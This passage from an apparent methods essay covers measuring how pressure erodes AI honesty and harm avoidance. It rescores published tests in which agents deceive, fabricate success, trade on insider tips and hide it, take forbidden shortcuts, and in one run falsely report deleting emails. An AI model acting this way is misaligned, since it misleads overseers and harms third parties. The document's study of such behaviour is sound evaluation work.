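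The Bayesian method can also give an interval for the odds ratio. The tester draws many plausible pairs of rates, calculates the odds ratio for each pair and takes the middle 95% of the results. For 0 harmful runs in 200 without pressure and 4 in 200 with it, this gives a 97% probability that pressure raised the harm rate, and an interval for the odds ratio from about 0.9 to 200. The standard non-Bayesian interval, based on Fisher's exact test, tends to be wider than necessary. But the Bayesian prior influences the harm results more than the lying results, because adding one imaginary failure changes a count of 0 much more than a count of 60.

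If the tester runs each prompt once with pressure and once without, the data are paired, and the advice is less settled. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that accounts for the pairing. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared methods for tests with fewer than 100 items and found that an older interval by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage and produced fewer false positives.

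Like Bowyer and colleagues, Arawjo recommends using Wilson intervals for single rates and avoiding the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed runs. If all 200 runs in a harm test are safe, every resample will also be all safe, so the bootstrap interval will have zero width.

A better interval can't make up for having too few failures. If pressure had no effect, each prompt whose outcome changed would be equally likely to change in either direction. The chance that four changes would all go the same way is 2 × 0.5⁴, or 12.5%. If no neutral runs fail, the tester needs six harmful runs under pressure to bring that chance below 5%.

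### What a 1% grading error does to a ratio

Suppose a grader correctly flags a share s of the true failures and wrongly flags a share f of the safe runs. If the true failure rate is t, the measured rate is

s·t + f·(1 − t)

In the table below, the grader catches every failure but also flags 1% of safe runs. The harm rate is lower than in the invented example, to show what happens when false flags outnumber failures.

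| | True rates | Measured rates | True failure ratio | Measured failure ratio | True odds ratio | Measured odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0.1% to 0.4% | 1.1% to 1.4% | 4.0 | 1.27 | 4.0 | 1.27 |
| Lying | 30% to 50% | 30.7% to 50.5% | 1.67 | 1.64 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The true ratios show more erosion for harm avoidance than for honesty, but the measured ratios show the reverse. False flags add about one percentage point to each harm rate, which is much larger than the real rise. The percentage-point change is nearly unaffected, because the grader's errors multiply it by s − f, which is 0.99 here.

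This can matter at higher harm rates too. If harm rises from 1% to 4% and the grader wrongly flags 2% of safe runs, the odds ratio for harm falls from 4.1 to 2.0. With the same grader, the odds ratio for lying is still 2.3.

A grader that misses half of all failures but never flags a safe run halves both rates, so the failure ratio stays the same and the percentage-point change halves. The odds ratio for harm barely changes, but the one for lying falls from 2.3 to 1.9.

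All of this assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rate in both conditions. If it wrongly flags 1% of neutral runs and 4% of runs under pressure, perhaps because pressure makes the model write in a more sales-like style, the measured harm rate will rise from 1% to 4% even for a model that never does harm.

### How far graders disagree about harm

Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models grade the same responses. The graders' estimates of how often Llama-3.1-8B refused harmless prompts were 8.61% and 8.71%, while their estimates of its harmful compliance rate were 0.11% and 1.12%. The published margin of error for the 0.11% figure is 0.02 percentage points, so switching graders changed the estimate by about 50 times that margin. The graders disagreed mostly about answers that gave indirect help or surrounded their help with disclaimers.

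The correlation between the two graders was 0.990 for refusals of harmless prompts and 0.356 for harmful compliance. Some of this gap may be a ceiling effect, because correlations tend to be low when most values are close to zero. One of the researchers read 50 cases on which the graders had disagreed, and agreed with one grader in 47 and with the other in 41. Those add up to 88, which is hard to reconcile with 50 real disagreements, so the check doesn't show which harm rate is more accurate.

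*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automatic graders with 6,642 human labels. The researchers collected answers from four open-weight models, mostly to adversarial prompts, and kept only those that one automatic grader scored as harmful. According to the paper's counts, people judged 1,437 of them harmful, or 22% (the paper appears to have swapped its two percentages). On a balanced subset, four other graders did only slightly better than chance on average.

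This sample leaves out the plain refusals that graders find easy, so it understates their accuracy on a whole test. It also can't show how much harm they miss. But a reported harm rate is made up of the answers a grader flags, and most of these flags were false. The human labels had errors too. The researchers reviewed 90 of the hired workers' labels and agreed with 95% of them, which is good enough for measuring a rate of 50% but not a rate of 1%.

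False flags accumulate when a test counts any failure in a series of attempts. If a grader wrongly flags each safe answer with independent probability f, the chance of at least one false flag in k attempts is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. At a false-flag rate of 0.1%, that chance is 63% over 1,000 attempts, and one attack in the study makes up to 10,000. The problem is smaller in a pressure test that counts a prompt as failed if any of ten runs fails, where a false-flag rate of 1% gives a 9.6% chance.

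Measurement mistakes can also make a model look safer than it is. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve measurement defects, six of which had this effect. The researchers sent disguised requests, some harmful and some harmless, to four small open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B refused 99% of both kinds, while Qwen2.5-7B refused 91% of the harmful requests and 30% of the harmless ones. A test with only harmful requests would rank Llama as slightly safer, even though it refused disguised requests at the same rate whether or not they were harmful.

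The models also differed little in how often they refused disguised harmful requests. Their refusal rates spanned 8 percentage points, compared with 57 when the requests were in plain text. Zhang and colleagues estimated by resampling that four identical models would typically show a range of about 4 points by chance alone. They did not report how often the disguised requests produced harmful answers, because their yes-or-no harm grader flagged 61% to 70% of responses to plain, harmless prompts.

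The same thing could happen in a test of pressure. Adding threats and targets makes a prompt longer and stranger, which might make a model refuse more requests of every kind. Its harm rate would stay near zero, and a tester who had not included matched harmless requests might conclude that pressure had not weakened the model's harm avoidance.

### Correcting for the grader

If s and f are known, a tester can recover the true rate from the measured rate m as (m − f)/(s − f). But f is hard to estimate precisely enough. Suppose someone checks 200 safe answers by hand and finds that the grader wrongly flagged 2. The Wilson interval for f runs from 0.3% to 3.6%, which is far too wide to recover a true rate of 0.1%.

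Reading every flagged run is often a better solution, and it is practical when failures are rare. If a grader flags 1.1% of 10,000 runs, someone can remove most of the false flags by reading 110 transcripts. This doesn't find the harmful runs that the grader missed, which are among the other 9,890.

Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which adjusts the grader's average over all runs by the average difference between human and grader scores in a random sample that people have labelled. The method needs at least a moderately good grader, and its advantage over using the human labels alone grows with the correlation between human and grader scores.

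In Arawjo's simulations, running significance tests directly on grader scores produced too many false positives. For yes-or-no outcomes, closer agreement between the grader and human raters reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. Simple percentage agreement is an even weaker check near the ceiling, because a grader can score high while missing every harmful run. If the true harm rate is 0.4%, a grader that labels every run safe will agree with a perfect human rater 99.6% of the time.

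Rare harm also makes it harder to correct grading mistakes using a random sample of runs. At a harm rate of 0.4%, a sample of 200 runs has a 45% chance of containing no harmful runs, and such a sample can't show how much harm the grader misses. A sample of the same size from a lying test with a 30% lying rate would contain about 60 lies.

### Why mixing prompts shrinks the odds ratio for lying

An odds ratio can mislead when a test combines prompts with different neutral rates, even with unlimited runs and a perfect grader. In the table below, pressure multiplies the odds of failure by exactly 4 on every prompt, and each pooled row averages two equally common prompts.

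| | Neutral rate | Rate under pressure | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying, prompt A | 10% | 30.8% | 4 |
| Lying, prompt B | 90% | 97.3% | 4 |
| Lying, pooled | 50% | 64.0% | 1.8 |
| Harm, prompt A | 0.1% | 0.4% | 4 |
| Harm, prompt B | 1.9% | 7.2% | 4 |
| Harm, pooled | 1.0% | 3.8% | 3.9 |

A reader who saw only the pooled rows would conclude that pressure affected harm much more than lying. Pooling different kinds of prompts can change the odds ratio, a property statisticians call non-collapsibility. Unfair sampling isn't the cause, because both conditions contain the same prompts in the same proportions.

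The other three measures don't have this problem, because their pooled values are weighted averages of the values for the separate prompts. Pooling hardly changes the odds ratio for harm, which is close to the failure ratio when failures are rare.

*Transportability of model-based estimands in evidence synthesis* (2022) shows that when every group has the same odds ratio but a different starting risk, the pooled odds ratio is closer to 1 than the shared one. *Rothman diagrams* (2023) adds that pooling never moves it past 1, and that the two differ greatly only when the effect is strong and the starting risks are very different. So when the effect is the same on every prompt, pooling can make erosion look smaller, but it can't create or reverse it.

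The loss is smaller in moderately varied tests. In an example from *Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022), pooling two groups with neutral rates of 18% and 62% lowers the odds ratio from 2.7 in each group to 2.2 overall. Lying tests may well vary more, since they can mix prompts on which a model almost never lies with prompts on which it nearly always does.

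Pooling prompts with different neutral rates can reverse the comparison between lying and harm. In the invented example, the pooled odds ratios were 2.3 for lying and 4.1 for harm. Suppose the 30% neutral lying rate averages 5% on half the prompts and 55% on the other half. If pressure raises the average to 50% with the same odds ratio on every prompt, that odds ratio must be 3.9. If the two neutral rates are 2% and 58%, it must be 6.0. Harm prompts with neutral rates of 0.1% and 1.9% would need an odds ratio of only 4.2 to reach an average of 4%, so the same four published rates are consistent with a larger odds ratio for lying on each prompt.

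The pooled odds ratio and the odds ratio for individual prompts are both valid, but they measure different things. *Prognostic Covariate Adjustment for Logistic Regression in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2024) explains this difference for medical trials, where the two agree if the treatment has no effect. The pooled ratio describes the test as a whole. The ratio for individual prompts is closer to what a researcher needs to judge how far pressure shifted a disposition, and it requires results for each prompt.

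### Models that keep the prompts separate

The simplest remedy is to run each prompt once in each condition and count the prompts whose outcome changed. If 12 prompts fail only under pressure and 3 fail only in the neutral condition, the estimated odds ratio within prompts is 12/3, or 4. This assumes that the odds ratio is the same for every prompt, but assumes nothing about how the neutral rates vary. It also ignores every prompt with the same outcome both times, so a harm test with 4 changes in one direction and 0 in the other again requires dividing by zero.

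A hierarchical model uses all the data by making more assumptions. For each kind of behaviour, it describes the failure rate pᵢ on prompt i as

logit(pᵢ) = aᵢ + bᵢx

where x is 0 in the neutral condition and 1 under pressure, aᵢ is the prompt's neutral log odds, and bᵢ is the shift due to pressure. The model treats the values of aᵢ as draws from a normal distribution, and likewise the values of bᵢ. It estimates the mean and spread of each distribution from all the prompts together. Estimates for prompts with little data move towards the average, which statisticians call partial pooling.

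*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, presents software for fitting Bayesian models of this kind to AI evaluations. It recommends the approach even for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. In one demonstration, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding items and 84% of 6,768 reasoning items correctly. A plain average over all items would be about 78% because most items tested reasoning. The Bayesian model put overall performance midway between the two domains.

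Partial pooling works less well near zero if the prior is unsuitable. In that demonstration, Luettgau and colleagues give the overall average on the logit scale a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which puts 95% of the probability between rates of about 12% and 88%. That is reasonable for those benchmarks, but a harm rate of 1% is 4.6 standard deviations from the prior's mean. Used alone on a test with 0 harmful runs in 200, this prior would produce an estimate of about 2%, but it would barely change the estimate from a lying test with 60 lies in 200. Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking what a prior implies before fitting the model, which should reveal the problem.

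The assumption of a normal distribution may also suit lying better than harm. A heavily trained model might always refuse nearly every harmful prompt but often comply with a few unusual ones. A normal distribution describes two such clusters badly, and with few failures the data may not show the poor fit. The statistical model also assumes a logistic curve, so the size of a shift near zero again depends on the curve. The fitting procedure can also fail, so Luettgau and colleagues advise checking that separate runs of the algorithm have converged on the same answer.

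If an analyst models the effects of pressure on lying and on harm as draws from one distribution, the poorly measured effect on harm will be pulled towards the well-measured effect on lying, which shrinks the difference the analyst is trying to measure. Giving each behaviour its own average effect avoids this but makes the estimate for harm less certain.

Luettgau and colleagues suggest treating two models as equivalent if the narrower of their intervals falls completely inside the wider one. This rule would be a mistake here. The interval for the lying odds ratio, 1.5 to 3.5, falls inside the interval for the harm odds ratio, 0.5 to 170, only because the harm test provided so little information. An interval for the ratio of the two odds ratios would show the uncertainty clearly.

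How the data are grouped can matter as much as the choice of statistical model. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) put 141 prompts about biological research to 19 AI models, five times each, and estimated that the odds of refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. The 95% interval was 14.6 to 30.3 after allowing for similarity between runs of the same prompt, and 5.7 to 77.6 after allowing for similarity between runs of the same model. The second interval is much wider because only four of the models were Anthropic's, and repeated runs don't increase that number.

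A pressure test with 200 runs may likewise use only 40 prompts, each run five times. If a model nearly always responds to a given prompt the same way, the test gives little more information than 40 independent runs. If none of the runs are harmful, the rule of three then gives an upper limit on the harm rate of about 7.5%, instead of 1.5%.

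## Published pressure tests rescored on every measure

The choice of measure changes the conclusion from published data, as it does in the invented example. Most published tests cover only lying or only harm. The few that cover both use small models, but their published rates are enough to recalculate the four measures.

### Deception that starts near zero

Xu and colleagues built DecepEval so that the neutral and induced versions of each task share the same facts, files and tools. Any tool failure occurs at the same point in both versions, with the same error message. The induced version adds a threat, a reward, a gap in checking or a conflict between goals, all of which are pressure in the broad sense. The table shows rescored results for four of the nine models on the long-horizon tasks, in which an agent must keep its account accurate over many steps.

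| Model | Deception rate | Rise in points | Failure ratio | Honest runs lost | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% to 47.8% | 46 | 31.9 | 47% | 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.7% to 97.1% | 42 | 1.78 | 94% | 28 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 50.5% to 98.5% | 48 | 1.95 | 97% | 64 |
| Grok 4.5 | 3.1% to 99.6% | 97 | 32.2 | 99.6% | about 8,700 |

The first three models' rates rose by similar numbers of points. GPT-5.6 Sol eroded far more than the other two by the failure ratio, but least by the loss of honest runs, because it stayed honest in about half of the induced runs and the others almost never did. The odds ratios for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4-Flash are almost equal, and the data can't establish which is higher. The printed percentages fit a total of 550 long-horizon pairs, so GPT-5.6 Sol deceived in about eight neutral runs and DeepSeek V4-Flash stayed honest in about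 eight induced ones. If the runs are independent, the 95% interval for each odds ratio is roughly 30 to 130.

Grok 4.5's range contains the ranges of seven of the other eight models, so by the containment rule its rate changed more than theirs on any scale (though at the top of the range it leads DeepSeek V4-Pro by about one run). GPT-5.6 Sol is the exception because it started lower. All four measures still rank Grok 4.5 above it, though the two models' failure ratios are nearly equal. The odds ratio of 8,700 means little, since it depends on about two honest runs and would double if one of them had been deceptive.

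The measures can give different results even for one model and one behaviour. Under pressure, Claude Sonnet 5's deception rate rose by about 25 points on both tool-use tasks (11.1% to 36.2%) and long-horizon tasks (53.1% to 78.6%). Deception became 3.3 times as common on tool-use tasks and 1.5 times as common on long-horizon tasks, but honest runs became 28% less common on the former and 54% less common on the latter. If one of these task families had measured harm, the same figures could have supported a claim that pressure affects lying more than harm, or the reverse.

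Honesty tests can also have a neutral rate near zero. In nine of the 27 combinations of model and task family, the neutral deception rate was below 5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 2.2% or lower in all three families. Honesty tests of such a model have the same ceiling effect as refusal tests, and grading mistakes matter as much. Xu and colleagues checked their judge, Claude Fable 5, against human annotators on 100 instances and found 97% agreement. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of honest runs, GPT-5.6 Sol's true failure ratio on the long-horizon tasks would be about 94 instead of 32, but the rise in percentage points would hardly change.

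DecepEval also shows that deception rates vary with the kind of pressure. On the tool-use tasks, rewards produced the most deception in eight of the nine models, and threats and strict constraints produced the least in all seven models not made by DeepSeek. A gap between honesty under rewards and harm avoidance under threats would therefore partly reflect the difference in pressure.

### Disinformation and unsafe encouragement in the same posts

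*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) applied the same pressure to both behaviours, and in one of its two models the failure rates were almost equal before training. El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to compete for attention. In the social media task, the model wrote two posts about a news article, 20 simulated users played by GPT-4o-mini chose between them, and training made the winning post more likely. In one version, the model also learned to predict the users' comments. GPT-4o then checked posts about 1,024 new articles for disinformation and for encouragement of unsafe behaviour. The neutral rates were measured before training, and the table shows the change after the version of training that included comment prediction.

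| Model and behaviour | Failure rate | Change in points | Failure ratio | Safe posts lost | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, disinformation | 1.66% to 4.79% | +3.13 | 2.89 | 3.2% | 2.98 |
| Qwen, unsafe encouragement | 1.60% to 1.86% | +0.26 | 1.16 | 0.3% | 1.17 |
| Llama, disinformation | 7.78% to 5.53% | −2.25 | 0.71 | none (2.4% gained) | 0.69 |
| Llama, unsafe encouragement | 0.98% to 1.37% | +0.39 | 1.40 | 0.4% | 1.40 |

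On every measure, Qwen3-8B's honesty declined faster than its harm avoidance. The containment rule fails by only 0.06 points, because the disinformation rate started slightly above the unsafe encouragement rate. That gap is less than one post in 1,024, and only a very unusual scale would make it outweigh the rest of the change.

Sampling error is a bigger worry than the choice of scale. If GPT-4o scored all 1,024 posts, disinformation rose from about 17 posts to 49 and unsafe encouragement from about 16 to 19. The odds ratio for disinformation is 2.6 times the one for unsafe encouragement, with a 95% interval from about 1.1 to 6.1 if the counts are independent. This supports the claim that honesty eroded faster, but only weakly, because the interval barely excludes 1.

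Llama-3.1-8B moved the other way, with disinformation falling from about 80 posts to 57 and unsafe encouragement rising from 10 to 14. Since one rate fell and the other rose, all four measures show that harm avoidance eroded and honesty did not. But a rise of four posts could easily be chance, and the interval for the ratio of the two odds ratios runs from about 0.8 to 4.9, which includes 1. Training on the winning posts alone, without the users' comments, moved all four rates in the same directions as in the table.

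El and Zou's averaging hides the disagreement between the models. They take the mean of the relative changes across both models and both training methods, and report that social media disinformation increased by 71%. The mean rate rose only 11%, from 4.7% to 5.2%. Qwen3-8B started from a much lower rate than Llama-3.1-8B, so each extra false post added far more to its percentage increase.

The study is also weaker evidence about lying than about disinformation. El and Zou did not test what the models believed, so an inflated death toll could be a careless error that training on attention-grabbing posts made more common. A news article probably gives a model few opportunities to encourage dangerous behaviour, which may have kept that rate low regardless of the model's disposition. GPT-4o can make mistakes, although human evaluators checked its accuracy. The competition changed the models'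 weights, whereas a sales target in a prompt changes only the situation, and a model might respond quite differently to the two.

### Honesty and third-party harm in one set of scenarios

Reblitz-Richardson built the pressure into the situation instead. The main set has 248 scenarios, each with a pressure-free twin, and covers five kinds of temptation. Another 152 scenarios, called harm twins, match the originals in how much harm is at stake but involve a different norm. They help separate the effect of the harm family from that of scenarios being more harmful.

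The main result is how often OLMo-3-7B-Instruct acted against its own judgment. In 19% of the scenarios where it was tempted, it took the option it had judged wrong in most of its runs, compared with 10% in the twins. The paired difference was 10 points (interval 0 to 19). When the system prompt ordered the wrong action, the rate was 58%, so the test could have detected a much larger effect.

| Temptation | Acted against its own judgment (95% interval) | Part due to pressure, in points of probability (95% interval) |
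|---|---|---|
| Fabricating success | 22% (8 to 34) | 8 (2 to 13) |
| Taking a forbidden shortcut | 14% (3 to 29) | 2 (−4 to 8) |
| Favouring one's own group | 21% (8 to 39) | 12 (5 to 20) |
| Harming an absent third party | 22% (6 to 41) | −1 (−9 to 7) |

The last column weakly suggests that honesty erodes first, but the approximate interval for the difference between fabrication and third-party harm runs from −1 to 18 points. The honesty tests also included a second family of scenarios, in which a user disputed a true answer without offering new evidence. The model rarely gave in, and 34 of those 40 scenarios showed no meaningful pressure effect. A tester who used only that family would have concluded that honesty was very robust.

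The self-contradiction rate leaves out harm that the model approves of. In 11 of the 56 original harm scenarios, OLMo-3 took the harmful option and also judged it right, so it didn't contradict itself. An ordinary harm test would count all 11 as failures. OLMo-3 fabricated and judged that right in only 4 of the 56 fabrication scenarios, so the matching self-contradiction rates of 22% don't mean that it did harm as often as it fabricated.

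The evidence that pressure affects actions more than judgments depends on the scale used. In the scenarios where OLMo-3 was tempted, pressure raised the average probability of the wrong option from 28% to 44% when the model acted, and from 16% to 26% when it judged. Acting shows the larger effect in percentage points (16 against 10) and in odds ratio (2.0 against 1.8), but the failure ratio is about 1.6 for both and slightly higher for judging. Reblitz-Richardson's figure for the part due to pressure is the rise in acting minus the rise in judging, so it relies on the percentage-point scale.

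### A training effect that depends on the scale

Reblitz-Richardson also followed OLMo-3 through its training, using 586 scenarios chosen without regard to how any model had behaved. After fine-tuning on example answers, the part due to pressure was 1.5 points. The next stage was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The last stage, reinforcement learning, added 0.4 points (interval 0.04 to 0.78), which looks like a small increase in the model's susceptibility to pressure.

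But reinforcement learning also made the model's choices more decisive, which alone can produce such an increase. Suppose a model's log odds of taking the wrong option are −1.5 without pressure and −1.0 with it. The probabilities are 18.2% and 26.9%, a rise of 8.7 points. If training then multiplies all log odds by 1.2, they become −1.8 and −1.2, and the probabilities become 14.2% and 23.1%, a rise of 9.0 points. The effect of pressure appears larger even though training only scaled the log odds.

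Switching to log odds doesn't help, because the shift also grows on that scale, from 0.5 to 0.6. Reblitz-Richardson found that the effect of reinforcement learning on OLMo-3 also appeared in log odds, then divided by each version's output scale to correct for how sharply it separates the options. The change due to reinforcement learning was then 0.005 in the new units, with an interval from −0.016 to 0.026, so the data no longer showed an increase.

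The mismatch is different for the DPO stage, which left the part due to pressure almost unchanged on the probability scale (−0.1 points, with an interval from −0.6 to 0.5) but reduced it by 0.039 (0.008 to 0.069) on the normalized scale. Someone using the probability scale would conclude that the last stage made the model slightly worse, while someone using the normalized scale would conclude that the middle stage made it better.

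Reasoning before acting raises the same problem. Reblitz-Richardson asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct either to think about what was at stake or to restate the situation at similar length. Compared with restating, reasoning cut the probability of the wrong option by 35 points under pressure and 21 points without it. Measured in points, reasoning seems to work especially well against pressure, but the ratios are similar, with 30% of the original probability left in one case and 32% in the other. Reblitz-Richardson added the ratio analysis after seeing the first result, but discloses this and reports both analyses.

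In a further set of 264 scenarios, following a written approval rule lets someone absent suffer a loss, and openly breaking the rule prevents it. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, chose to break the rule and prevent the loss in 54% of scenarios without reasoning and 25% with it. Reasoning therefore improved the results if breaking the rule counts as the failure, but mostly worsened them if allowing the harm does, even after accounting for cases in which the model contacted the approver instead.

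All of these results come from small models and may not hold even for closely related ones. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tulu 3, from the research institute Ai2, started from the same pretrained weights, but pressure accounted for 2.8 points in Meta's model and 0.1 in Tulu 3. The difference must come from how the two developers trained them afterwards.

### Counting lies only after misconduct

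In some tests, the agent has something to lie about only if it has already misbehaved. In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulated an investment firm and gave an agent a public recommendation to hold a stock and a private tip about a coming merger. They recorded whether the agent traded on the tip, whether it hid the reason in its report, and whether it kept up the deception when a manager asked directly. They tested seven open models, alone and in teams of three, under five kinds of pressure: an existential threat, a high or low risk of getting caught, and a strong or weak earlier refusal.

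The paper gives each deception rate in two ways. Single agents made the illegal trade in 35.4% of runs. Of those runs, 90.8% ended in a deceptive report, which is 32% of all runs. For teams, the trading rate was 68.2%, and deceptive reports followed in 91.4% of those runs, or 62% of all runs. The two versions are related by

share of all runs with a lie = share with misconduct × share of misconduct runs with a lie

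The deception rate nearly doubled across all runs but rose by only 0.6 points among runs with misconduct. Teams produced more deceptive reports almost entirely because they made more trades that they had reason to hide.

The apparent effect of pressure also depends on the choice of denominator. The table compares the existential threat with the average of the other four settings, which can be calculated from the pooled rates because every setting had the same number of runs. The deception figures count runs in which the agent deceived in its report and again under questioning.

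| | Other four settings | Existential threat |
|---|---|---|
| Single agents: misconduct | 33.9% | 41.5% |
| Single agents: deception, all runs | 29.8% | 36% |
| Single agents: deception, misconduct runs only | 88% | 87% |
| Teams: misconduct | 61.4% | 95.6% |
| Teams: deception, all runs | 56% | 87% |
| Teams: deception, misconduct runs only | 91% | 91% |

Over all runs, the existential threat raised team misconduct by 34 points and team deception by 31, so restraint against both seems to have eroded about equally. Among runs with misconduct, deception didn't rise at all, so only restraint against misconduct seems to have eroded. These figures compare the threat with four other kinds of pressure, not with a neutral condition, so they understate the effect of pressure.

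Neither denominator measures honesty alone. When the deception rate is calculated over all runs, an agent that never trades on the tip gets a perfect honesty score without facing the temptation to lie. The deception rate also can never exceed the misconduct rate, whatever the agents' dispositions.

Counting only misconduct runs creates a selection problem, because pressure changes which runs qualify. Suppose that in 100 neutral runs an agent misbehaves in 10 and lies about it in 9. Under pressure it misbehaves in the same 10 runs and 40 more, and it lies in the same 9 and in 20 of the new ones. The deception rate after misconduct falls from 90% to 58%, although no run became more honest. The steady 91% in the table could also be the result of changes that cancel out.

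Whether continued deception or misconduct rose more in teams still depends on the measure. Among agents that had filed a deceptive report, 96.5% of single agents and 99.8% of teams kept deceiving under questioning. That is a rise of 3.3 points, compared with 32.8 points for misconduct. But the rate of honest admissions was 94% lower in teams, while the rate of runs without misconduct was 51% lower. The odds ratio was about 18 for continued deception and 3.9 for misconduct, though the figure for continued deception depends heavily on how the very few admissions by teams were classified.

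The denominator also matters when judging training. Onyame and colleagues fine-tuned the models on general honesty examples unrelated to insider trading. Deceptive reports by teams fell from 62% to 32% of all runs, mostly because agents made the trade less often. Misconduct fell from 68% to 37%, while the share of misconduct runs with a deceptive report fell only from about 91% to 86%. Training for honesty might have made the agents more careful about rules in general, or more likely to mention the tip and then realise that they couldn't use it.

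A single model, GPT-OSS-120B, made all of these classifications using a fixed rubric. The rates are also weak evidence of whether the same models would help with violence. Insider trading breaks the law and damages other investors, but nobody in the scenario is hurt directly.

### Harm rates that start well away from zero

Harm rates in *MemeEconomy* are high before any pressure. In the normal condition, its ten models chose memes from the most harmful category 26% to 79% of the time, although the prompt warned that moderators might remove harmful memes. Under a threat of elimination, the rate rose in every model, by 14.8 percentage points on average. The harmful memes contain slurs, mockery of disability or false claims about public figures, which are milder harms than the ones refusal training concentrates on. Still, harm avoidance clearly started well below the ceiling and fell further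 under the threat.

The comparison again depends on the measure. The share of harmful choices rose from 39.1% to 60.9% for GPT-5.1 and from 78.8% to 89.6% for Gemma3-12B, a small open model. GPT-5.1's rise was twice as large in percentage points, but the share of harmless choices fell by 51% for Gemma3-12B and 36% for GPT-5.1. The odds ratios were almost equal, at 2.4 for GPT-5.1 and 2.3 for Gemma3-12B.

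The number of choices used to calculate each rate is unclear. According to the paper, every experiment used 98 instances, but no whole number out of 98 gives GPT-5.1's 39.13%. The smallest count that fits is 9 out of 23, and 36 out of 92 also fits. With 23 choices in each condition, the 95% interval for GPT-5.1's odds ratio would be 0.7 to 7.9. With 92, it would be 1.3 to 4.4. The consistent direction across ten models is better evidence than any single model's rise.

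*MemeEconomy* also has a conditional denominator, because it counts acknowledgements of harm only among harmful choices. GPT-5.1's share fell from 100% to 42.9%, which could be a selection effect if pressure mainly added borderline memes that the model would not have commented on anyway. Selection can't be the whole explanation, because acknowledged harmful choices also fell as a share of all choices, from 39% to 26%, even though the model made more harmful choices overall. Harmful choices without an acknowledgement rose from none to 35% of all choices.

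In a variation on the experiment, three of the models advised a client instead of investing for themselves. They acknowledged harm in a larger share of their harmful choices, by 12.6 points on average, but they also chose harmful memes more often, by 9.1 points. The agent's own stake seems to affect how candid it is, while the prospect of a profitable meme is enough to lead to harmful choices. These figures don't measure lying, but they suggest that candour and harm avoidance can depend on different parts of a situation.

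### Runs in which there is nothing to hide

*AgentDecept* uses tasks that are closer to everyday work. It has 477 tasks under pressure, derived from 257 tasks in simulated applications such as email and shopping, and each has a matching version without pressure. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of email queries, deleted nothing, and told the user that it had deleted every eligible thread. Other models had very low rates of deception. GPT-6 Astra deceived in only a few runs, and Claude Opus 5 in none of the runs that the judge could classify.

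Claude Opus 5's starting rate of lying depends heavily on the test. It is at the ceiling in *AgentDecept* but far below it in DecepEval's long-horizon tasks, where the model deceived in 58.3% of neutral runs. The two benchmarks use different tasks, judges and definitions, and nobody has run one judge on both sets of transcripts.

One of *AgentDecept*'s six task categories applies pressure by corrupting a tool or file, which gives the agent a failure to lie about that it may not have in the clean version. Part of any difference between the two versions would then come from the failure itself. *DecepEval* avoids this by making the same tools fail in both versions, so its neutral runs show how the model reports a failure without other pressure to deceive.

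Other tasks have the opposite problem, because the agent may never encounter the pressure. It can finish before a scheduled message arrives, or never call the affected service. Suppose pressure raises deception from 5% to 25% in agents that encounter it, but only half of them do. The measured rate would be 15%, a rise of 10 points instead of 20. Excluding the agents that never encountered the pressure would recover the 25% only if the remaining agents were otherwise similar to those excluded. An agent that works longer or checks more services is more likely to encounter the pressure and may also be more honest.

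*AgentDecept* calculates its deception rates only over runs that the judge could classify, and reports the share of those runs separately. That share matters most when deception is rare or ambiguous. If the judge labels 10 runs deceptive and 70 honest but cannot classify another 20, the published rate is 12.5%, while the true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 30%. Pressure may well make reports more evasive and so leave more runs unclassified. Rescoring the pairs properly therefore requires the number of deceptive, honest and unclassified runs for each model in both conditions.

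## Study designs that depend less on the choice of scale

A tester who can vary the amount of pressure can pick two failure rates, such as 30% and 50%, and measure how much extra pressure it takes to move each behaviour from the first to the second. This replaces comparing how far the two behaviours' failure rates rise. Rescaling both failure rates in the same way doesn't change the result, because lying and harm each still reach the two chosen rates at the same pressures as before.

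### Giving way later but not more slowly

Let d be the pressure level, with d = 0 for the neutral condition. Suppose that a model's log odds of failure are

- −0.85 + 0.8d for lying
- −4.6 + 0.8d for harm

The neutral rates are then 30% and 1%, as in the invented example.

| Pressure level | Lying rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 48.8% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 67.9% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 82.5% | 10.0% |
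| 4 | 91.3% | 19.8% |
| 5 | 95.9% | 35.4% |
| 6 | 98.1% | 55.0% |

The lying rate starts at 30% and reaches 50% after 1.06 units of pressure. The harm rate doesn't reach 30% until about 4.7 units, but it then rises to 50% as quickly as the lying rate did, over another 1.06 units.

A test at only two levels would miss this. Between levels 0 and 2, lying rises by 38 percentage points and harm by less than 4, which looks like a large asymmetry.

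The odds ratios would also have shown equal erosion here, but only because both curves are logistic. If the curves were cumulative normal instead, with the same neutral rates and each unit of pressure adding half a probit, the odds ratio between levels 0 and 2 would be about 5 for lying and 10 for harm. Going from 30% to 50% would still take the same amount of added pressure for both, about 1.05 units.

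The harm rate could also start rising later but rise faster. If its log odds rose by 1.6 per unit instead of 0.8, it would reach 30% after 2.3 units and 50% only half a unit after that. A developer would want to know this, because a harm rate that stays low under moderate pressure could then become high under slightly more.

### The same dispute about forgetting

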